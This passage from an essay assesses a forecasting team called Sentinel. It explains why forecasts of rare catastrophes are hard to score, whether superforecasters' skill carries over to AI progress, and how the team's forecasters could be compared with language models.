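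### Why catastrophes are hard to score

The forecasts that matter most to Sentinel are the hardest to check. Suppose the forecasters give 1% to each of 100 independent disasters and none of them happens. The chance of that is 37% (0.99^100) if the true probability of each disaster is 1%, and 5% (0.97^100) if it is 3%. A clean record of 100 forecasts is therefore some evidence against 3%, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.5% or 0.1%, so a team could exaggerate every danger tenfold for years without its record showing it.

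The Brier score doesn't help much with forecasts of unlikely events. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009. If the true probability is 3%, forecasting 1% worsens the score by an average of only 0.0004 per question, which is much smaller than the noise. Showing reliably that the 3% forecaster was better would take more than 1,000 independent forecasts, or over 20 years at one a week.

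Real forecasts are also far from independent. If Sentinel estimated each week for 100 weeks the chance that China would invade Taiwan within the next six months, the forecasts would cover about two and a half years, or roughly five separate half-years. Five half-years without an invasion would be likely whether the risk in each was 0.5% or 5%.

The best available substitute is to score forecasts of events that could lead to a catastrophe. Wars that kill thousands, attacks on water supplies and outbreaks that cross a border happen often enough to provide a test, and Sentinel asks about all of them. Good calibration on those questions would be a reason to take its 0.5% for Taiwan more seriously, but the team could still be wrong about how often such crises turn into disasters.

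### Does the skill carry over to AI?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economies, usually with deadlines within a year or so. Starting from a base rate and adjusting a little works well on those subjects, but it is risky when forecasting something that is growing quickly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but some of the nearer-term questions have resolved. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in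 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

More recent forecasts had the same problem. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had missed by the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

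These results are a reason not to assume that a good record on ceasefires transfers to AI, but Sentinel's forecasters may not share the error to the same degree. Bilge works on AI policy, and in 2024 Samotsvety's forecasters, including several of Sentinel's, put the risk of an AI catastrophe within a decade at 9.7%, which suggests that they expect the technology to become powerful.

### Human forecasters and AI models

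AI models now make forecasts too. Testing them on past events can be unfair, because a newer model's training data may include the outcomes. Researchers therefore ask models and people about events that haven't happened yet, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

On one such public test, superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI model in 2026, but only by about 0.017 on the Brier scale. Extrapolating the trend suggested that AI would catch up around November 2026, so the human lead may already be gone. A good part of the test is about data series, such as whether a price or a temperature will be higher in a month, where software has an advantage. Questions like whether Iran would reopen the strait depend more on judging a few people's intentions with little data, and a model could match superforecasters on average while doing worse on these.

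Sentinel could cheaply test whether its forecasters are more accurate than language models. It already pays for models to read the news, and it could have one or two of them answer the forecasters' questions each week before the brief comes out. Within a year it would have several hundred pairs of forecasts made on the same questions and the same days. If the forecasters were more accurate, Sentinel would have much better evidence of their skill than a tournament from 2021. If the models were more accurate, Sentinel could use them for the routine questions and leave the forecasters to decide what to ask, a skill that none of these tests measures.
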